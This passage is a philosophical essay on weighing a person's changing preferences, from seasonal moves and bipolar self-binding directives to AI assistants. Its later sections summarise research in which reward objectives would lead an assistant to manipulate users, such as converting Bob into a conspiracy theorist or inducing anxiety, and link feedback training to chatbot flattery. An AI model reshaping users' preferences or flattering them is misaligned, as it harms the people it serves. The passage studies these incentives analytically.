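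If they move at each change, they score 14 + 15 = 29, less the cost of two moves. With a cost of *c* per move, this is better than staying in the country if

29 − 2*c* > 15,

which is true if *c* is below 7. A move that costs 7 is as bad as losing three and a half months in the city when they want to be there. This comparison doesn't depend on how strongly they want the country, since they satisfy that preference either way.

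Moves can also take time. Suppose the person asks to move only when their preference changes, and then has to wait *d* months in the old place. Each year they lose *d* months in the country at a strength of 3 and *d* months in the city at a strength of 2, so they score 29 − 5*d* before costs. If *d* is above 2.8, they would score less than the 15 they would get by staying in the country, even if moving were free. If the wait were five months, they would live in the country only in months when they wanted the city, and would score 4.

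They can avoid this loss by asking early, because they know when their preferences will change. But then they have to arrange to leave the city while they still want to stay. Someone who acted only on their preferences about the present couldn't do this.

A person whose preferences change at random can't ask early either. Suppose that each month, whatever they wanted the month before, they have a 7/12 chance of wanting the city and a 5/12 chance of wanting the country. Staying in one place gives the same average score as before. But they now change their mind nearly six times a year, so moving each time is better than staying in the country only if each move takes less than 2.4 off their score. If every move took a month to arrange, they would score about 14.4 even if moving took nothing off their score, less than the 15 from staying in the country.

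### What each rule advises

The following table assumes that the person's preferences alternate regularly, with no delays. The person can live in the city throughout, live in the country throughout, or move each time their preference changes. If they move, each move reduces the value of the phase it begins by *c*, so the city phase is worth 14 − *c* and the country phase is worth 15 − *c*.

| Rule | If a move costs 2 | If a move costs 10 |
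|---|---|---|
| Follow the present preference | Move at each change | Move at each change |
| One vote for each month | City | City |
| One vote for each standing preference | Tie | Tie |
| Strength times duration, or the diagonal rule | Move at each change | Country |
| Weighted average, with 0.7 for the phase that is choosing | Move at each change | Whichever place they want when they choose |
| Conditional preferences | Move at each change | Depends on how they rank the possible years |
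| Follow the first self | City, if they began in a city phase | City, if they began in a city phase |
| Protect the phase that does worst | Move at each change | Move at each change |
| Fair shares for the two standing preferences | Move at each change | Long periods in each place |

Voting by months always favours the city because the city phase has a majority and would rather not pay to move. With more options and phases, the votes could cycle, as they did for the woman with the field. The weighted average is stable when moves are cheap. But if a move costs 10, the person would choose in January to live in the city permanently, by 9.8 to 4.5, and in July to live in the country permanently, by 10.5 to 4.2.

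Binding the person to their first preference would keep the plan consistent, but it would let that preference override later ones only because it came first. This is hard to defend when both preferences are equally well informed.

If each wish is conditional on the person still having it, the two wishes don't conflict about where to live in any given month. But the person still needs a ranking of whole years to decide what to do if moving is too expensive. One of the wishes might instead be an ideal that applies even in months when the person would rather be elsewhere, such as living in the city all year to look after a neighbour. Moving at each change would then frustrate that wish every summer.

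### Whether it is irrational to pay for every move

In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody describes someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then pays another nickel to swap back, and ends up with the original banana and two fewer nickels. Doody thinks we can explain why this seems irrational without any norm of rationality that applies across time. Doody's explanation is that we like to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves, and the person who swaps back has missed a chance to hide something unflattering. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, also rejects arguments that infer what it is rational to prefer from how rational people would behave over time.

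The person with two homes doesn't need either defence if a move costs less than 7, because no other plan in the table then scores higher than moving twice a year. Like the fruit trader, they pay twice and end up where they started, but in between they have spent seven months in the city and five in the country, each time when they wanted to be there.

The harder case is a cost between 7 and 14. At a cost of 10, each phase still gains from its own move, by 4 in the city and 5 in the country. But the yearly total is only 9, compared with 15 for staying in the country. One could defend the moves as the only way to give the city phase anything.

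That defence fails if longer stays are possible. Over twelve years, moving at each change gives the city preference 12 × 4 = 48 and the country preference 12 × 5 = 60. If the person instead spends six years in each place, and 10 is deducted from each preference for one move, the city preference gets 6 × 14 − 10 = 74 and the country preference gets 6 × 15 − 10 = 80. Both totals are higher, so moving every year is wasteful when each move takes away 10. However, some individual phases now get nothing, so anyone who treats each year's phases as separate selves with separate claims could still object to the longer stays. But if there are really only two standing preferences, moving at every change stops being reasonable once a less burdensome way of sharing the time would serve both better.

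### Binding oneself during a well phase

Bipolar disorder can bring a much more serious kind of repeated reversal. People with it have episodes of mania or depression, usually with periods of good health in between. When well, they may want to be treated during the next episode, but they may refuse treatment once it begins. A *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, is a document in which people ask clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust.

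Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that clinicians should often trust the earlier preference. They describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. His manic episodes last a few months each, and during one of them he lost everything in his flat, including his bed. P hates compulsory treatment, but when he is well he asks for it to start at the first signs of mania, before he does any damage.

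Under their proposal, P would write the directive with a clinician while he was well. It would list his warning signs, such as fast speech, irritability and "bible-bashing". If these appeared and he refused treatment, clinicians would assess whether he still had *decision-making capacity*, the ability to make decisions about treatment. They would treat him against his will only if he had lost it. Otherwise he could refuse treatment or cancel the directive.

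One argument for this arrangement is that mania usually removes the ability to decide. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 per cent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. Another argument is that P's values when he is well are the ones that persist over time, and mania interrupts them. P also knows what he is asking for, since he has been through both mania and compulsory treatment many times, unlike someone planning for dementia, who has never experienced it and probably won't recover from it.

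Gergel and Owen deny that P suffers from weakness of will. People who lock up their savings expect that they will still want to save when they also want to spend, so a penalty can still influence them. When P is manic, his ordinary priorities no longer hold him back, so penalties and persuasion have little effect.

But the proposal may not give P everything he wants. He asks for admission "even if I seem to still have some control", but he could refuse it if the assessment found that he still had capacity. Gergel and Owen hope the warning signs will help assessors recognise a loss of capacity earlier, though the directive can't guarantee early treatment.

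Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, would let the directive bind some people who still have capacity. They focus on *spiralling*, the period when symptoms are returning but treatment could still prevent a relapse. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so a person may be competent enough to refuse treatment but less competent than when they signed the directive. They also argue that the earlier decision may better reflect what gives the person's life meaning, and that the restriction is temporary, like stopping a man at a damaged bridge until we find out whether he knows about the damage. After recovering, the person can cancel the directive.

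The argument from degrees of competence isn't enough on its own. People are often less competent when they are tired, but that doesn't make their morning decisions binding in the evening. Standing and Lawlor accept that their arguments are needed in combination. The strongest is probably that the restriction is temporary, provided that delay would do lasting damage.

The law varies between countries. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008 (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*). Gergel and Owen mention a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment if a woman showed two of eight signs, including buying presents and inviting people to dinner. They object that people also do these things when they are well, so clinicians should assess capacity too.

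### What people with bipolar disorder want

Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, surveyed people on the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list, which had 20,134 members, and 932 people with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed the questionnaire. The researchers asked whether it was a good idea for people to state that they want their care plan respected even if they disagree with it during an episode. In response, 719 (77 per cent) said it definitely or probably was, 120 (13 per cent) were neutral and 90 (10 per cent) said it wasn't. When the researchers counted only those who would also work on a plan with a doctor, support fell to 69 per cent.

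These figures may overstate support. The response rate, including carers, was only 5.61 per cent, and people already interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The sample was 71 per cent female and 64 per cent university-educated. Experience of compulsory treatment doesn't seem to put people off self-binding. The third of respondents who had been through it were somewhat more interested than the rest, although this difference wasn't significant under a stricter statistical test. Trust in health professionals was a better predictor of interest.

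Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave:

| View | Number | Common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Thinking becomes distorted during illness (411 people) |
| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical problems in writing or using a directive (36) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical problems (33); thinking during illness can be valid (26); overriding a refusal is disrespectful or violates rights (26) |

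One opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. This person apparently thinks mania is worth having both when well and when manic, so there may be no conflict for a directive to settle.

Most respondents were presumably well when they answered. If so, the survey mostly recorded what people want for their ill phases while they are well. Looking back after an episode has the same limitation. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues interviewed 22 people in Germany, including six with bipolar disorder, for *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022). One of the six had destroyed many things while manic, and had often wished since then that colleagues had succeeded in getting them committed. This is good evidence that a person's preferences agree from one well phase to another, but it can't show that their preferences while manic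 agree too.

### What could justify favouring one phase

Strength and duration don't explain why the well phase should prevail. Suppose P's preference for early treatment has a strength of 2 during the nine months of the year when he is well, and his preference against it has a strength of 10 during the three months when he is manic. Multiplying strength by duration favours refusal, by 30 to 18. Duration alone favours treatment, but it would favour refusal if he were manic for most of the year, even though the damage would probably be greater.

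Many writers have doubted that the earlier phase should have priority. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles on the subject in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*. The idea that directives promote autonomy appears in 38 articles, and the idea that they diminish it in 26. Doubts about whether a past self's wishes should override those of the present self appear in 15.

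The damage that P's manic phase does to his other phases is a reason to treat him that doesn't depend on which self is the real one. When he recovers, he has to live without his property and repair his relationships. The diagonal rule ignores his earlier wish to be treated, but it can count this damage because his later selves will want their property and relationships when the time comes. It must also count how much he hates the treatment while he is manic. But damage alone can't justify force, since we don't usually let others detain people with full capacity to stop them from ruining themselves financially.

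Loss of capacity helps explain the difference. If P can't apply what he knows about mania to his own case, his refusal isn't just one more preference to weigh against the rest. But assessors could misuse this reason by treating disagreement with doctors as proof of incapacity. This reason also leaves open what to do about people who are spiralling but can still decide.

*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes another test, under which a person has the authority to make a Ulysses contract only if their earlier will is a better expression than their later will of the values they still hold at the later time. This might work in the case of Jessica, a single mother in her fifties whom Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues describe in *Ulysses looks back* (2026). She made a directive in England, where the law doesn't specifically support such directives. She was about to start a new job and wanted early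 treatment if she became ill, so that she wouldn't lose the job. But she knew that when she was manic she tended to stop taking one of her drugs, because avoiding weight gain then mattered more to her than calming the mania. If she still cares about her job and her children during an episode, her directive may express her values better than her refusal does.

Under this test, the more completely an episode replaces a person's values, the less authority their directive has, even though people who have such episodes may be the ones who most want a directive. We could avoid this by saying that P's ordinary values are still his during mania, even when they have no influence on him. But then we need a reason to say this about P and not about Brenda, the atheist who became a believer at the Vatican. One difference is that P's ordinary values have returned after every previous episode.

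A preference's return isn't enough by itself, however, because the wish to live in the city also returns every year. In July, the person with two homes is fully capable of deciding where to live, and their wish to live in the country expresses what they value at that time. A January contract to stay in the city would therefore fail the test. But suppose that every July they are tempted to sell their city flat, although they still care about being able to return in September. A contract not to sell it before September could pass.

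## Which rules an AI assistant could carry out

A contract like this needs an enforcer, which could be an AI assistant that remembers people's requests and acts on them for months or years. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat well. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

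The assistant will order the food if it follows Alice's present preference and refuse if it treats her first request as binding. Unlike P during a manic episode, Alice is presumably capable of making the decision both times, so the assistant can't cite a loss of capacity as a reason to refuse.

The assistant can also change what Alice wants. Suppose its developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She may end up eating badly every day and being truly satisfied, though this would have horrified her when she made the first request. So a rule for an assistant must combine Alice's preferences sensibly without rewarding the assistant for giving her preferences that are easier to satisfy.

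### A model of preferences that an assistant can change

Researchers often model a system's series of decisions as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new situation with some probability. The reward and the probabilities depend only on the current situation and the action, not on what happened earlier. The system looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward.

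In the standard model, the *reward function*, which scores what happens, never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a set of reward functions, one for each *cognitive state* the person could be in. A cognitive state includes the person's preferences and any beliefs and emotions that affect their judgements, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate the three. In their model, an action can change the person's cognitive state as well as their situation.

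Let R(θ, *t*) be the score the person would give, in cognitive state θ, to what happens at step *t*. For any policy, these scores form a grid like the earlier ones, with a row for each cognitive state and a column for each step. If one policy got the highest total from every state the person could reach, the assistant could follow it. Otherwise, its designers have to decide which scores to count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so.

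In the table, θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θₜ their state at step *t*, and θₙ their state after *n* steps. P₀ is the probability of a state if the assistant does nothing. The sums run over all the steps, and in the fourth row also over all the states.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises, on average | Closest rule for changing selves |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, *t*) | Count only now-for-now preferences |
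| Final reward | Σ R(θₙ, *t*) | Follow the last preference |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, *t*) | Follow the self who is present at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ P₀(θₜ = θ) × R(θ, *t*) | Use the preferences the person would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, *t*), but only with policies that don't affect how the person's states develop | Count only now-for-now preferences, and don't change them |
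| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, *t*) for the next step only | Follow each present preference about the present |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ′, *t*), where θ′ is one chosen state | Follow an ideal self |
| ParetoUD | No single total (explained below) | Give every self a veto |

The fourth objective resembles Dorsey's view that a preference can't be a reason for the choice that creates it. None of the eight objectives is a version of Pettigrew's weighted average, in which several selves within the same life score the same events.

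Some of these objectives resemble those developers already use to train AI systems. A recommender system that maximises clicks is close to using real-time reward, because people click according to their state at the time. Chatbot developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the training favours the kinds they prefer. This is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

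### When it pays to change the person

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal as soon as the assistant stops. His scores for each step are:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

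Under real-time reward, an assistant with *n* steps left gets 10*n* by leaving Bob alone. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, the first push costs 100, because he is still his old self, and each later one earns 100. The total is

−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200,

which is more than 10*n* if there are at least three steps. Over five steps, the totals are 300 and 50. The assistant would therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he now strongly objects.

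This is the same problem as Bricker's complacency pill, except that the assistant now has a reason to administer it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the assistant can cause an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, real-time reward favours the change over a long enough period, because any reward lost in bringing it about is lost only once.

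A defender of real-time reward might say that if Bob really minds, the penalty for the first push should be much larger than 100. To protect him over *n* steps, it would have to exceed 90*n* − 100, which is 8,900 over a hundred steps. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and so on without end. Bob's two selves could do this if the scores were bids, but not if the scores measure how strongly he feels. A better reply is that Bob already objects to every later step with a strength of 100, and real-time reward leaves those objections out because he will have lost them by then.

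Final reward is even worse for Bob, since it favours converting him when there is only one step. Leaving him alone scores 10 and converting him scores 100, because the conspiracy theorist does the scoring. On Pettigrew's rule, the answer would depend on the weights. Over five steps of conspiracy theories, the original Bob would score the whole sequence at −500 and the conspiracy theorist would score it at 500. If the original Bob has weight *w*, converting him is worth 500 − 1,000*w*, compared with 50 for leaving him alone. The assistant should leave him alone if *w* is above 0.45, but if every step had equal weight, the original Bob would have a weight of only 0.2.

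### When the first preference does harm

Initial reward avoids this problem if Bob starts as his present self, because the assistant gains nothing from how he will score things later. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later came to his senses by chance, it would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Asking him again every so often might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he believed them.

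Ignoring later preferences doesn't stop the assistant from changing them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but the assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike it and score each step at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because Derek would have approved of every step before he became a poet.

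Natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had done nothing. But under final reward, the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that his ambition returns and he approves of the years he spent hating his work.

Under real-time reward, the assistant leaves Derek alone, which Carroll and colleagues think is right. Some of the philosophers discussed earlier might hesitate to agree, because Derek's ambition is an ideal that he wants to fulfil whether or not he enjoys it. But even if that is a reason to help him start, it is a weak reason to keep pushing him for the rest of his life when he wants to stop.

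Designers could also try to prevent manipulation by making the assistant look only one step ahead. It would then leave the original Bob alone, because the benefit of converting him comes later. But short-sightedness creates other incentives. In another example, users score clickbait higher at first, but it makes them lose trust in the recommendations, so they give lower scores later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, though it would have a reason to avoid it if it looked further ahead.

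### A veto for every self

ParetoUD takes a different approach. Let V(θ, *p*) be the expected total score that the person would give to policy *p* in cognitive state θ. The assistant may follow *p* only if

V(θ, *p*) ≥ V(θ, doing nothing)

for every state θ that the person could reach. "UD" stands for this condition, *unambiguous desirability*. Among the policies that meet it, the assistant chooses one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other permitted policy is better according to some state and worse according to none.

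This rule gives every possible self a veto, including selves who will never exist. Its advantage is that nobody needs to compare the strengths of different selves' preferences. But when the selves disagree, doing nothing is often the only policy that no self vetoes. For example, the present Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and the Derek who hates writing vetoes the push into poetry.

For Alice, the answer depends on what happens if the assistant does nothing. If she can't buy food without the assistant, doing nothing means no fast food, and the Alice who wants to be healthy can veto ordering it. If she would otherwise order it herself, doing nothing leads to fast food, and the Alice who wants it can veto any interference. The rule therefore favors whichever of her two requests matches what would have happened anyway.

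Unanimity can also permit something that makes a person worse off. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every Charlie he could become prefers drinking two units to drinking one, so none of them vetoes the plan. But he would then score his days at −5, down from −1. The veto doesn't prevent this because each Charlie compares the two amounts of water with his own level of anxiety held fixed. To object to the anxiety, he would have to rank combinations of an outcome and an attitude, as in the earlier section on conditional preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changing from one cognitive state to another.

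### The same numbers with a different story

Changing the story can change what seems right, even if the scores stay the same. Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will give her energy. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, even though she knows she won't want that at the time. Her scores and the effects of the assistant's actions are the same as Bob's.

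Any objective that uses only these scores and effects must treat Bob and Diana alike. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana, at least gently, but leave Bob alone. Those who think nudging Diana is paternalistic can treat the two cases alike, but they would also have to restrict teachers and therapists whose students or clients resist at first and are later grateful. Everyone else needs to tell the assistant more about the change, such as whether it involves deception. Pettigrew similarly holds that people needn't give weight to selves whose values they find abhorrent, and the utilities alone can't determine which values those are.

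### What the assistant would have to know

Rules also differ in how much information they need. The following table compares some of the eight objectives with rules from earlier sections:

| Rule | Dated record of past wishes | Strengths on a common scale | Forecast of later preferences | No-assistant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the present preference | Only the latest | No | No | No |
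| Initial reward | Only the first | No | No | No |
| Conditional preferences | Yes, with their conditions | No | Yes | No |
| One vote for each year | Yes | No | Yes, but only rankings | No |
| Real-time reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted average | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | No | Yes | Yes, as they would be without the assistant | Yes |
| Veto for every self | No | No | Yes, for every self the person could become | Yes |

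A dated record is the easiest of these to provide. Preference strengths are harder, both for the reasons given in the discussion of how to compare them and because the assistant would have to infer them from what people say and do.

Carroll and colleagues suggest forecasting preferences by learning from large numbers of people. Designers would group people who are in the same cognitive state and learn one reward function for each group. They would then use records of how people move between states to predict what one person will want. This assumes that people in the same state score things alike and change in similar ways. The method might work for tastes in music, but Fernando's assistant would need several decades of records on people who once cared about charity as he does.

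The baseline is also difficult because, after someone has used an assistant for ten years, it is hard to say what they would now want if they had never had one. Even in the simple clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what counts as doing nothing. They chose showing ordinary news and admit this was somewhat arbitrary.

An assistant can learn a person's conditional preferences by asking. When Alice makes her first request, the assistant could ask whether to refuse even if she changes her mind after thinking it over, or only if she gives in to a craving. Her answer wouldn't settle how much authority her first request has, but the assistant would know what she had asked it to do.

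### Why the assistant needs a memory

An assistant that has all this information can still fail to follow a consistent plan. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows why with someone who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. But each day of delay halves the value of play, while work keeps 90 per cent of its value. If we add up the values of both, four possible plans come out as follows:

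| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same four plans will have the same values, so the person will play again. They end up playing every day, which is the worst of the four.

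This person keeps changing plans, as the woman who traded chocolate did. Her discounting wasn't exponential, but this person discounts each aim exponentially, which would be consistent if they had only one aim. The plans change because two aims with different discount rates are added together. Pitis proves that if scores depend only on the current situation, no method of combining such aims meets a set of plausible conditions. The main conditions are that the combined preferences fit expected utility theory, today's preferences about tomorrow match tomorrow's, and the person is indifferent between two plans that are equally good for every aim.

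The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each day, the assistant multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's discount factor. On the second day, play then has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working every day is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. The assistant needs to remember only one extra number for each aim. Without some memory of this kind, Alice's assistant could agree to one last takeaway every evening.

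But the person is now following the first day's plan forever, even if their preferences change. Pitis therefore proposes *historical discounting*, which gradually moves the weights back towards those the person currently has. A number between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the past persists. Pitis tests this on someone who gradually comes to value playing once every ten days:

| Persistence of the past | What the person does | Value by the first day's standards |
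|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.9, the first self gets 97 per cent of what it could have had, and the later selves also get the occasional play they want. This compromise is attractive partly because the first self cares very little about the distant future. If Alice's first self cares as much about her health in thirty years as about next week, she would lose more as the assistant's weights changed.

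### Telling a change of mind from noise

The model treats every change in a person's scores as a change in the person, but people also give inconsistent answers when nothing important has changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with moral judgements. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. People saw eight facts about each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and how much they drank before their diagnosis.

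Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which took place over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On these six, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

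This measure doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Someone who chose the first patient nine times and the second once would get the same score whether the odd answer came in the middle, like a slip, or at the end, where it might be a change of mind. So the researchers also built a statistical model of each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that some people gradually changed how they decided.

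Instability made people harder to predict. For AI models each trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training, and this decline was clear in three of four tests.

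The more consistent participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an assistant should follow their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that designers should also collect people's reasons.

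The study covered only two weeks and used imaginary patients, so it provides little evidence about changes like Fernando's. But it roughly indicates how often people contradict themselves when their values have had little time to change. If an assistant treated each new answer as coming from a new self, it would identify a new self every few days.

### Assistants that hold people back

An assistant can reduce the effect of slips by averaging a person's values over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine what would happen if everyone had an assistant of this kind. In their model, the assistant updates its picture of the user's values by the formula

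new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × current values,

where λ is its learning rate. With their standard setting of 0.1, current values make up 10 per cent of the new picture and past values the rest. The assistant is therefore using a weighted average of past and present selves. The three researchers cite Pettigrew's rule in their case against freezing people's values, but his average also includes future selves.

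The delay would matter to Fernando. Suppose his assistant starts with the stronger preferences used earlier, 10 for charity and 4 for family, and when he retires his preferences change to 2 and 9. The assistant will favour charity as long as his old values make up more than 7/13 of its estimate of his preferences. Each update reduces their share by 10 per cent, so the assistant would still favour charity after five updates and switch to his family at the sixth.

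The assistant in this model also pulls the user towards its own picture of them. Suppose that the circumstances to which people are adapting change at a steady speed *v*, that the user learns from them at rate *w*, and that the assistant pulls with strength α. In the long run, the user's values lag behind by

*v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*).

With the standard settings from the simulations (*v* = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence, 0.08 if α is 0.1 and 0.24 if α is 0.5. But the gap between the user and the assistant is always *v*/λ, or 0.02, so users can't check whether the assistant is holding them back by looking at how closely it agrees with them.

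Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users with assistants. After a sudden change in circumstances, users took longer to adapt if their assistants had more influence, and less time if the assistants learned faster. The researchers didn't study real users, so these results follow from the model's assumptions. One assumption is that circumstances determine which values serve people best, so any lag counts as a loss. But if a society is getting worse, adapting more slowly may be good, and the researchers accept that resisting some social changes can be morally necessary.

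### Limits on how far an assistant may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that assistants will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should decide which kinds of influence to allow. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes its test. Instead, they would have an assistant promote its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

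- *Inner coherence*: it must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, sense of identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it must not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it must not increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences depend.
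- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because once he had become a conspiracy theorist he would be happy with the change. A strict limit on influence would protect him, but it would also prevent the trainer from helping Diana. Epistemic integrity is more useful because it can separate the two cases. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. Kanwal and Tran can make this distinction because their model represents beliefs separately from preferences.

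The same limit would stop Alice's assistant from reassuring her with false claims about her health. It wouldn't resolve the conflict between her two requests, because she may know exactly how unhealthy the food is and want it anyway. Kanwal and Tran also don't specify how large each limit should be or which baseline to use. They suggest the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Designers would still have to decide how much change is acceptable, but they would have to state their decision openly.

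### How well current models keep up

Even an assistant that only follows present preferences has to know what they are. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 leading AI models on this in *HorizonBench*. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive. She mentions the new job without saying that her preference has changed. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, and the model has to choose which of five answers suits her now.

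The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong answers matched the old preference, and every model chose it in more than a quarter of its errors. The questions were hard by design, because they included only those that five models had all got wrong without seeing the conversations. Long histories don't seem to be the main difficulty, because two of the newest models did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations. But adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

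An assistant shouldn't assume that every event changes what people want, either. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, participants rated six preferences that it might affect, and they rated them again two weeks later. Large changes in at least two of the six followed only 17.5 per cent of the 470 experiences. Most of these experiences were presumably less important than becoming a chief executive, but an assistant that assumed such a change after each one would have been wrong more than four times out of five.

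Some models answer with an old preference even after the user has said that it changed. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user first prefers to learn visually, then says that they prefer reading, and later mentions the visual preference as one they no longer hold. When such a mention came closer to the final question, a Qwen model answered with the old preference 36.7 per cent of the time, up from 14.8 per cent. GPT-4o never made this mistake, so better models can avoid it.

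When an assistant isn't sure whether a preference has changed, it can ask, but how it asks may affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For instance, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the figures are equivalent. An assistant that asked Alice whether she still cared about her health might therefore get a different answer from one that asked whether she was hungry.
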